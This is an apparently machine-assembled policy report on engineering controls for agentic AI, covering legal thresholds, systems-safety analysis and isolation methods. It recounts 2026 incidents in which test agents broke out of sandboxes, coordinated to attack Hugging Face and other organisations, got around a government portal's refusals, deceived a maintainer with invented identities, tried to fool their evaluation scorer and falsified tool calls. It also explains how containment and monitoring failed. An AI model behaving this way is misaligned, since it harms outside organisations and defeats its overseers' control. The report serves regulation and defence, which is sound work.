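# Mandatory engineering controls for catastrophic failures in agentic AI systems

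## Agentic systems and what counts as an emergent catastrophic failure

An agentic AI system is an AI model together with the software, tools, permissions and accounts that let it carry out many steps towards a goal. Businesses use such systems to write and run code, answer customers, move data between services and place orders. The steps take effect in live computer systems, so an error can delete a record or send a payment before anyone sees it. Mandatory engineering controls would require the people who build or run agents to put technical limits on them, and would let auditors test whether the limits hold. Such a requirement needs a clear description of the failure it should prevent. Here the failures are emergent, meaning that they come from the interaction of parts, and catastrophic, meaning that the harm is very large, although neither word has a settled definition.

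### The parts of an agentic system

Suppose an online shop's nightly order report did not arrive, and an employee tells an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent's model takes in text and produces more text. Given the request and a list of available tools, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for an action outside the model, in this case opening the reporting job's log. The model cannot open the log itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool call. It does so with a credential (here the password of a database account that the shop's engineers created) and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

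The log shows that the disk is full. On the next pass, the model outputs a plan to free some space and a call to list the largest tables. It then outputs a call to delete a table that looks like old test data, followed by a call to restart the job. The harness returns the result after each call. This cycle of planning, acting and observing continues until the report appears or the harness reaches a limit on the number of passes.

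The harm this system can do to the shop depends mostly on its tools and credential. The delete call fails if the database account can only read, but the same call can erase customers' orders if the engineers gave the account full rights months ago for another job.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They object that these texts tend to treat agency as a property of advanced models. They argue that a very large model that only produces text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. They also hold that autonomy is not a matter of degree, since a system either runs in such a loop or does not.

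Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had instead treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that increase it. These are underspecification (the operator gives a goal without saying how to reach it), directness of impact (no person stands between an action and its effect), goal-directedness and long-term planning. The disagreement matters less for regulation than it seems to, because the presence of a loop with tools can determine whether a rule applies to a system, and the four characteristics, above all directness of impact, can determine how strict the rule should be.

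### What an engineering control is

An engineering control is a technical mechanism outside the model that limits what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. The read-only database account is an example. Training is a different kind of safeguard because it changes how likely the model is to output a harmful call but can't block the call once it is output. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each request, has the same limitation. The model processes it as text and can still output a call that contradicts it. Only the tools strictly limit the agent, although Osmond and Jego describe an agent's purpose as "strictly bound" by both its system prompt and its tools.

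Management duties, such as keeping a risk policy or appointing a responsible officer, direct people rather than software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) assumes a baseline of both technical and organisational controls for a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The technical controls include sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agent's code runs), access controls, and human approval for commands outside an allowlist, which the company has cleared in advance. The organisational controls include reporting channels, central triage and governance oversight.

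Published material from developers and legislators described the technical mechanisms in fair detail but did not specify who writes the policies that those mechanisms enforce. This is a real weakness, because how well an allowlist works depends on the person who last edited it. Engineering controls therefore also need sound management. Auditors still test them differently from risk policies. They test an engineering control by sending a forbidden call and checking whether it fails, whereas testing a risk policy requires reading minutes and interviewing staff.

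Human approval is only partly an engineering control, because the term covers the mechanism that holds a call until someone releases it but not that person's judgement.

### Legal thresholds of catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to either the death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people" or "more than one ..." in property damage or loss. In either case, the harm must arise from a single incident.

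Size alone does not satisfy the definition. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

- providing expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

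The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. In the bill print hosted by the New York State Senate, the threshold is more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars in a single incident, with the same three kinds of conduct. Under that print, lost equity value does not count as property damage, so a fall in a company's share price after an accident does not count toward the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it aligns some key definitions with California's, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's codified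 listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

The threshold of fifty people has no engineering basis. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people, alongside the same billion-dollar threshold.

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a numerical threshold for deaths or damage. Under *Article 3*, it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market, whether through the models' reach or through effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Under *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.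 Article 3 sets a far lower bar for a "serious incident", which can be a single death or serious harm to property or the environment.

A threshold of harm is easier to build rules on than the European wording, because two people with the same facts will usually agree on whether an event crosses it. The list of conduct in the American statutes suits engineering controls less well, because most of it describes crimes and weapons, and an accident may involve neither. The compute thresholds have a related fault, since they select models by the size of the training run, and the shop's agent could do all its damage with a model far below either figure. The useful core of these laws for requiring controls is therefore the idea of a failure whose harm passes a stated severity threshold in one incident.

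### Emergence and the systems view of safety

Older methods of hazard analysis focus on component failures. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that caused it, and failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail. Carlucci and colleagues set both aside for agentic systems because harm can come from interactions between components that are working properly. They turned instead to a tradition of analysis that starts with the whole system.

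Its theory is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within bounds called safety constraints. Controllers keep it within them by sending commands to a controlled process and receiving feedback about its state. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system rather than of any single part.

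System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the theory in four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Second, the analyst models who controls what, and with what feedback. Third, the analyst examines how each command could become unsafe: it may be missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. Fourth, the analyst traces what could cause each of these problems. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be the hardest to manage with AI, because the controlled system can act much faster than the people who control it.

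Carlucci and colleagues, for example, used the method to analyse a coding agent. One of the commands in their model lets the safety team kill a running instance of the agent. The command is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output, which can happen, for instance, because the decision procedure takes too long or a warning waits in a queue. In that case, harm occurs even though the monitor raised a warning, the team made the right decision and the command worked, and each of these parts would pass a test on its own.

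An emergent failure here is harm that arises from the interaction of steps, components or agents and that testing each one alone would not reveal. Such harm can still be foreseeable, and STPA is a method for identifying it in advance. Foreseeability matters because engineers cannot design a control against a failure they cannot predict, and because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only foreseeable risks.

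In this method, the analyst also inverts each hazard to obtain a constraint that the system must meet. For example, Carlucci and colleagues start with the hazard "safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities" and derive the rule that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do.

Regulators can rely on these analyses only to a limited extent. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, without operational data, and have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently and find other hazards. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis that guarantees a complete list of hazards, and they left interactions among several agents out of scope. STPA is good at producing candidate requirements, but it does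 not estimate how likely a hazard is or determine how much protection is enough.

### Loss of control as a question of time

Both American statutes refer to a model evading control and list "loss of control" that causes death or injury among the incidents that developers must report. Neither defines "loss of control". Definitions elsewhere vary widely. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which they also quote, uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

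Carlucci and colleagues give the most usable definition of loss of control for engineering purposes. They say that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They wrote this for AI developers' internal use of agents, specifically for changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation and deployment, but it applies as readily to a bank or a hospital.

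Each verb also corresponds to something an engineer can build. Isolation, permissions and checks on actions constrain an agent. Logs let people audit it, backups and staged changes let them reverse what it did, and a shutdown mechanism halts it.

Because the definition includes a time limit, we can check by measurement whether a failure meets it. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public record. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds completes 360 calls in that time. If the 40th call can do irreversible damage, the people monitoring the agent have no control over it, even if all their screens work. This would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because someone will stop the agent half an hour later. A rule about engineering controls has to count it, because the damage happens before anyone can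 stop the agent.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Agents take many steps, and small risks add up. Suppose that each step has a chance p of being harmful and that the steps are independent. The chance that one step is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n steps are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful (p = 0.0001), a run of 5,000 steps has about a 39% chance of containing a harmful one, and a run of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance. To keep the chance below 1% over 5,000 steps, p would have to fall to roughly one in 500,000. These values of p are illustrative and were not measured on any real agent.

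A check outside the model that stops nine in ten harmful calls, whatever their cause, lowers the effective p to 0.00001 and, by the same formula, reduces the 39% to about 5%.

Independence is a simplification that can mislead in both directions. Suppose an agent misreads its task in one run out of a hundred, and one step in a hundred is harmful in those runs, while no step is harmful in the others. The average p is still 0.0001, and the average number of harmful steps per run is still one half. But only about 1% of runs contain any harm, and each of those contains around fifty harmful steps. An operator who tested a few dozen runs could easily miss the harmful ones entirely. This kind of clustering is a reason to use automatic halts, because the first few harmful steps are a warning of the rest.

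Safeguards can fail together. Three checks that each miss one harmful call in ten will jointly miss one in a thousand only if their misses are independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe why the misses may be related. The same company policies govern the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds. Over months, staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions, delete alerts that never fired and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them loosen control. A model upgrade can have the same effect immediately, because the monitors are still calibrated for the old model.

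A more basic limit is that the formula counts only steps that are harmful by themselves. If steps are harmful only in combination, p is zero and the formula returns zero.

### Three hypothetical cases

In the first hypothetical case, the shop's agent deletes the live order database. Its account had full rights, and the table still had a name from when it was used for testing. Overnight, the backup job ran as configured and replaced the last good copy with a copy of the empty database. The failure is emergent because each part would have passed its own test, and nobody can reverse it. It is not catastrophic, because a shop's orders are worth far less than a billion dollars. The same sequence in a hospital group's records could injure more than fifty people. Even then, SB 53 might not cover it, because an agent that deletes data with a credential its owner gave it has not obviously committed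 a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control.

Suppose ten thousand agents pay invoices for hundreds of firms, and each has the sensible instruction to retry a failed payment after thirty seconds. One morning the payment network slows and some payments time out. The agents retry them, and the extra load slows the network further until it stops for two days. This is a clear example of emergence because no agent exceeded its own limits, and a test of any one of them would have shown nothing wrong.

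It is harder to say whether the failure would legally count as a catastrophe. Both states' statutes cover damage to intangible property, but a late payment may not be property damage at all, and neither statute defines "cyberattack". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act fits better because it lists disruptions of critical sectors among systemic risks. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and this network was working again on the third day.

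In the last case, a man sets an agent to break into a water utility's control system and leaves it running unattended overnight, and sixty people fall seriously ill. The case passes the threshold for people harmed and matches the statutory description of a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. It is not emergent, because he intended the harm and a test of whether the model assists with such requests could have revealed the danger. Some engineering controls would still help, such as a limit on which outside networks an agent can reach, but controls that depend on credentials or an off switch would not, because the attacker holds both.

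### Where the definition stays vague

A definition based on harm excludes near misses. If an agent reaches machines it should never have reached but damages nothing, the incident still shows exactly which boundary was missing. SB 53 partly covers near misses through its category of "critical safety incident", which developers must report. According to the text in AGORA, three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A boundary failure caused by misconfiguration, with no deception or injury, is not covered.

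Neither statute defines "single incident", so it is unclear how the term applies to harm that accumulates slowly. If an agent makes the same $20,000 error in 60,000 customer accounts over a year, the losses total $1.2 billion, and a lawyer could argue that this is one incident or 60,000. Barrett and colleagues note that the literature separates a decisive loss of control, which is quick and overt, from an accumulative one, in which small vulnerabilities build up until something triggers it. The loosening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe is accumulative. Because it doesn't happen on a particular date, a duty that begins with an incident comes too late, and only regular measurement of the controls themselves would show the change.

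Harm can also mix misuse with malfunction. The findings in SB 53 name both "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk, but an investigator cannot always tell them apart. Suppose a thief plants an instruction in a document, hoping to divert one payment. An agent processes the document and, because its account covers every customer of the bank, diverts forty thousand payments. The thief intended a theft, but nobody intended one this large. Classifying the case by intent would lead to a dispute over how much of the harm was misuse and how much was malfunction. Classifying it by the missing boundary is simpler, because the agent's account had far more access than the task required. The remedy would be the same if there had been no thief and the agent had misread an invoice.

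## How agents acted outside their limits in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked, or tried to attack, outside organisations. In September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its web portals. These disclosures made mandatory controls a regulatory question rather than a theoretical one, and led to a scientists' letter on containment and to new bills. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the agents, and those organisations had reasons to describe events favourably. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined part of the OpenAI case itself.

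### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the live production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI explains that it was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous security work, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on containment, running each agent in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet.

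The sandboxes could, however, reach an internal service that supplied software packages. This service could fetch material from outside, so it was part of the boundary, and agents used flaws in it to reach the internet. It also did not keep its users apart, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for it, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave messages for one another there without exploiting any flaw.

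The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, by OpenAI's count. They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had gone down, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weak points they knew of. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations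 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

The alert that led to this discovery came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys), and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If losing control means being unable to halt a system in time to prevent serious harm, OpenAI had lost control for the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, although its detection had worked. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself, so the same breach could have exposed both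 the systems and the tool monitoring them. This created a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

### What the agents did as a group

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never joined the board.

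The agents that looked for a way out had usually been given a very hard or impossible task. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness, and in some tasks that weakness cannot be used. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Once connected, the agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could use the results. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board in the hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. In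 their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that it was outside their task.

The agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the program that scored the evaluation, and METR cannot say how much of their coordination helped. Its findings are also limited because OpenAI chose the dates covered, supplied the data and could redact the text. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents do much of the reading, though it says they are often unreliable. I trust its message count, which comes from a copy of the board, more than its account of motives.

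OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly sought information on how the scorer worked. A containment rule does not depend on which is right. Their disagreement over records matters more. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received. The falsified calls were all small tests, but they suggest that audits based on transcripts alone may be unreliable.

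### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In each run, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network supplied by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without Anthropic or Irregular knowing.

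Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 against the same company caused the worst harm. In these runs, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into an application at the third organisation.

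The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so reading 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have given Anthropic about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Testing the connection before the first run would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

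### The UK AI Security Institute's live-internet runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' security classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

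Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of a general rate because the harmful steps clustered in a few runs instead of occurring independently, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

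The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Real-time monitoring of the evaluation might have blocked the first action, but AISI had none. It also had not told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no permitted solution, but agents in other runs acted outside their limits even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

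### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was collecting information on public spending on medicines, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

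The portal was an old system, and its blocks were too weak to stop the agent. Any checks OpenAI applied to the agent also failed to stop it, even though the portal had clearly refused its requests.

OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face breach. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had logged it by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Better engineering would have done little to shorten this second delay, because people already had the information and failed to pass it on.

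In another case earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. There are probably many smaller cases. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

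### Were these emergent catastrophic failures?

The table compares the four best-documented cases. Its last column shows whether tests of each part alone would have missed the harm.

| Incident | Setting | Harm | Time to notice | Control at fault | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, reported by OpenAI and METR | Internal security test, reduced safeguards | Code run on 41 production workers; credentials and four private repositories taken | Nine days from the start of the attack; warning signs from May | Insufficient isolation around a shared service; shared credential; alerts that did not lead to a stop | Yes |
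| Three organisations, reported by Anthropic | Security tests with an outside partner, reduced safeguards | Credentials taken and production data reached; harmful package run on 15 systems | About three months for the earliest | Misconfigured internet connection; no live monitoring | No |
| Open-source project and others, reported by AISI | Government security test, reduced safeguards | None found beyond limited, contained effects | Up to three days | Internet access with too few limits; no purpose-built live monitoring | Mostly no |
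| Medicare portal, reported by Information Age | OpenAI research task on the open web | Aggregate statistics and internal file names accessed | Up to eight weeks | Weak blocks on an old portal; insufficient checks on the agent's actions | No sign of it |

The Hugging Face breach is the clear case of emergence. On 8 May, during a training run, one agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and OpenAI reports that they relied partly on information from the message board. A test of one agent in one sandbox would have revealed the attempts but not what the agents could do together.

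Anthropic's incidents also involved a combination of a prompt that ruled out the internet and a machine that was connected to it. But testing the machine alone would have revealed the open connection, so I would not call the incidents emergent. AISI's worst case came from one agent acting by itself. Its only emergent feature was that later agents found and used messages and accounts the first agent had left online.

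None of the four incidents was catastrophic. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, and nothing suggests damage close to the billion dollars specified in the Californian and New York laws. The Hugging Face breach does appear to match conduct those laws describe, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. On 13 July, agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to its software. The change was never released, but if it had been, the damage could have spread to the platform's users.

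A rule limited to failures that are both emergent and catastrophic would therefore have covered none of these incidents. That is a good reason to attach duties to the boundary, because an operator can test an outgoing connection today but can learn the size of the harm only after it happens.

### Reduced safeguards and ordinary use

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Their tests show what the models can do, and sometimes will do, when containment is the main protection. The tests don't measure how often a customer's agent would behave this way, and none of the four incidents involved one.

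The developers argue that their normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they take effect, on runs from the incident. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

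These are companies' claims about their own products. METR did not assess them, although it thought OpenAI's security classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. Even with a hundredfold reduction, the expected number of attempts stays the same if customers run a hundred times as many agents on comparable tasks. Part of the reduction also depends on a system prompt, which a business building its own agent may replace.

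Some evidence comes from tasks other than security tests. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files. The first message on the board, four days later, came from an agent that needed a missing file from a protein database. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics. In each case the agent met an obstacle during a routine task and went around it, which could also happen in an office. But two of the three cases were training runs inside OpenAI, and OpenAI was also running the third. AISI saw no clear indication that activity like that in its own case was happening outside testing.

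### Engineering failures or warnings about behaviour

The computer scientist Yann LeCun reads the incidents as engineering failures, and Anthropic considers its own three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had been told to attack a simulated target, and they treated real systems as part of the simulation because the prompt contained false information. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, focuses on OpenAI's missed warnings and weak governance. Even Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

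Others see a warning about how the models behave. AISI stresses that nobody told its agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming the package service alone. It found that agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as one training run went on, and that some of this probing had earned them reward.

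It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face breach was a publicity stunt, since Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had suspected a stunt meant to show off powerful products.

Anthropic's incidents give some support to both readings. All three models had an open connection that should have been closed, but they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the target as real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases. Still, the open connection made harm possible, and the models' behaviour affected how much harm followed.

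If the incidents are engineering failures, a regulator can take most of the controls it needs from existing security practice. It could require operators to test outgoing connections before a run, give each agent its own credential, and stop a run when a serious alert goes off. Auditors could check all of this without having to explain why the agents acted as they did.

If the incidents are warnings about how agents behave, those controls are still necessary, but they have to work against an agent that searches for gaps in them. Developers would also have to measure this behaviour during training. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

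The dispute over engineering controls is mostly about how strict the tests should be, and the record supports the stricter view. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An auditor who sent a forbidden request that afternoon and checked that it was blocked would have passed the service, but agents got through to the internet about 35 hours later.

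## Isolating agents from outside networks and systems

OpenAI's agents were already running in sandboxes when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a rule that required only "isolation" would have changed little. Containment means keeping an agent within a defined set of machines, networks and data. Engineers commonly do this in four ways, and the stronger ones prevent more of the work that people want agents to do. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (akingscote, 2026), describes a delicate balance between restricting an agent's permissions and letting it take many privileged actions.

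### From a process sandbox to an air gap

A process sandbox is the lightest form of isolation. The agent's code runs as an ordinary program on a shared computer, and the operating system blocks its access to certain files, devices and other programs. The engineer can also block its access to the network. The agent can still write and test code, but it cannot install software that needs control of the whole machine. A sandbox protects the computer only if the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no flaw that the agent can exploit. All the programs on the computer share that kernel, so one flaw can expose them all.

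A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among several such machines. An agent that takes over the operating system inside its virtual machine still controls only that machine. Virtual machines use extra memory, start more slowly, and complicate work that needs the host's own files or hardware. The isolation depends on the hypervisor being secure and on neighbouring machines being unable to affect one another through shared hardware. Both conditions failed when OpenAI set its own agents to look for weaknesses in its training environment. The agents found flaws that let them out of virtual machines and a way to communicate through a shared processor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

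Neither form controls network access by itself. An agent in a virtual machine with an open connection can reach any public website, as Anthropic's models did. That setup is more dangerous for outsiders than a simple sandbox with no connection. A rule therefore has to cover the machine and the network separately.

The third form is a separate network that denies outbound traffic by default. The agent's machine can reach outside systems only through a gateway, which allows connections only to a short list of destinations. This stops an agent from attacking a company that is not on the list or sending stolen data there. It also prevents open-ended research, because nobody can list in advance every site that a search will turn up.

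An allowlist makes each permitted destination part of the boundary, along with everything that destination can reach. In the Hugging Face breach, one such destination was a package service that OpenAI had permitted so that models could install software. Copying packages in beforehand would supply much of the same software without a route to the internet.

DNS, the service that looks up website names, also needs careful configuration. On 20 September, a DNS misconfiguration let one of OpenAI's models reach an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

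An air gap removes every connection between the agent's system and outside networks. People carry data in and out, and the isolation depends on them inspecting what they carry and never plugging in a network cable for convenience. The agent cannot work with live data. Most businesses would also have to host the model themselves, because their harness calls a model in the developer's data centre over the internet.

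Air gapping is sometimes defined more loosely. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* defines it as physical or logical isolation, so software that blocks all traffic would qualify. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes it as a physical cut. A law would have to specify which type it requires, because logical isolation still depends on the software having no flaws.

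James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed one of the stricter designs, a hypervisor called Guillotine that would combine an air gap, hardware-enforced limits and fail-safes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares the design to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

### What isolation has cost, and how well it has held

OpenAI tightened its isolation in two stages after July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, describes stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. The post reports "great cost and delays" without quantifying them, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold at that date. Its estimate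 of roughly 20% computing overhead is for monitoring only.

In the second stage, OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It built what it calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web material in which agents can practise browsing and using applications. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its change on 23 October.

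OpenAI's offline world is not fully air-gapped. After the Hugging Face breach, the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

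ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence that a layered defense can hold even when individual layers have flaws. But "easily" and "while hiding" are large qualifications, and OpenAI was testing its own system with the models it had at the time.

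OpenAI observed in July that its earlier models stopped when they met the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. A boundary that held for years against earlier models may therefore never have been seriously tested, so its record is a poor guide to whether it will contain newer ones. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* estimates that strengthening computer security enough for robust containment will probably take years, and adds that many more models may escape because AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security. If that is right, a mandate should require layered isolation and should not let operators rely on isolation alone.

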